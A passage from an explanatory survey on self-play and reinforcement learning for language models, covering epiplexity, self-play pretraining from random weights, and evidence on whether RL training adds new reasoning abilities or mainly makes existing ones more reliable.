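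Search is different because it works out the consequences of what a system already has. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so by the classical definition of information, AlphaZero's games contain almost none beyond the rules and the training program. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which is plainly wrong. The classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could derive perfect play from the rules immediately, but for any real observer that derivation is most of the difficulty.

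Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It can be roughly estimated by training a model on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Random noise gives almost no area because the loss never falls, and a single repeated letter gives little because the loss falls at once. Data with many layers of structure gives a large area because the loss keeps falling for a long time as the model learns new patterns. Simple rules can generate such data, so computation can create information in this sense. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure helps with any particular task.

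*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts a similar distinction. More computation can make information easier to reach, but it can't add information that the inputs lack. This limit therefore prevents agents from learning a shop's refund policy without contact with the shop. It matters much less in mathematics, programming and games, where the rules already determine the answers and the difficulty is finding them.

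### Training from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can learn from computation alone. It uses two networks with the same architecture but separate weights. Both start self-play with random weights, unlike the Qwen and Llama models in other experiments. One network, the proposer, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs each program, and the other network, the learner, practises predicting the output one byte at a time.

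Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the proposer for output that was hard to predict, but a program can always achieve that by adding random bytes. They chose a reward based on the learner's recent progress instead:

$$r = \big|\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e)\rangle\big|$$

The first part, the gradient, is the direction in which the output $y$ would move the learner's weights at round $e$. The difference in brackets is the change in the weights since the halfway point of the training so far, and $P_e$ rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The reward is high when the output would teach the learner something that extends what it has recently been learning. It is low for output the learner has already mastered, which hardly moves the weights, and for noise, which moves them in directions unrelated to earlier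 learning.

They then measured the learner's prediction error on real text, images, audio and DNA, none of which it had trained on. As computing $C$ increased, the error followed

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

For text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the error above the floor $E$. That rate is similar to or slightly better than published rates for training on real text, but the floor is higher. The model can learn to copy, count and recognise nested structures, but not the spelling of English words or the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and say they must come from contact with the world.

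The proposer clearly contributed, because the error fell much more slowly when programs came from a fixed random source in the same language. The proposer found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. New learners also did better when trained on programs from later versions of the proposer. Self-play did better than a hand-designed source of nested grammatical structures on images and sound, but worse on text and code.

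The largest models had fewer than 25 million weights, and each run used up to 34 billion tokens. Over that range the improvement followed the curve, which must eventually flatten at $E$. The researchers used text and DNA to choose the training settings, so real data contributed a little. Starting from a self-play model made later training on real data faster, but most of the advantage had disappeared by the end. The result is the best evidence so far that a loop can keep producing useful structure from very little. However, it concerns prediction and provides little evidence about whether two agents could keep finding new things to do in a shop.

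### New abilities or more reliable ones

A learner might also improve for a long time without learning to do anything new, if training only makes it better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is mostly what happens. They use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem with solve rate $p$ contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ on average.

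Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes one much easier for the model but removes a rare solution to the other:

| | Solve rate, problem A | Solve rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that the trained model does much better than its base model with one attempt per problem but much worse with 128. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved on an easier benchmark. Imitating a stronger teacher did extend what the models could solve,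 but a model in self-play has only a copy of itself to learn from.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that after short training runs, a small model solved 29 school-level problems it had failed before, but the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Most of the improvement came from better formatting, though longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

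*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to reward collapse, where ordinary training can't help with problems the model never solves, which are the ones that need a new approach. A curriculum can get around this by starting with easier versions. A proposer is also meant to supply easier versions, so Yue and colleagues' results on fixed sets of problems don't settle what a good self-play loop could achieve.

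Later experiments found some expansion of capability. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that use tools and found that the trained agent's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. Most of the improvement was in how the agent combined the information it retrieved, not in what it searched for. Zhai concludes that both sides are right, but about different kinds of task.

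Training also seems to help most with combining skills in other settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models could then handle more numbers than in training and some unfamiliar expression structures, though some deeply nested ones remained difficult. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems helped models solve chains of three.

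However, the model must first have the component skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model that learned the separate skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning solved 36.9% of unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for a version that only imitated solutions to combined problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews theoretical work finding that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing good solutions.

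The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time completes the task about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Every step was already within its range, and pass@k with an enormous $k$ would show no new ability, but in practice the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

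For self-play, such a gain matters most if it changes which tasks come next. An explorer that shares the improved weights could complete the ten steps and explore from there, whereas EXIF's frozen explorer almost never could.
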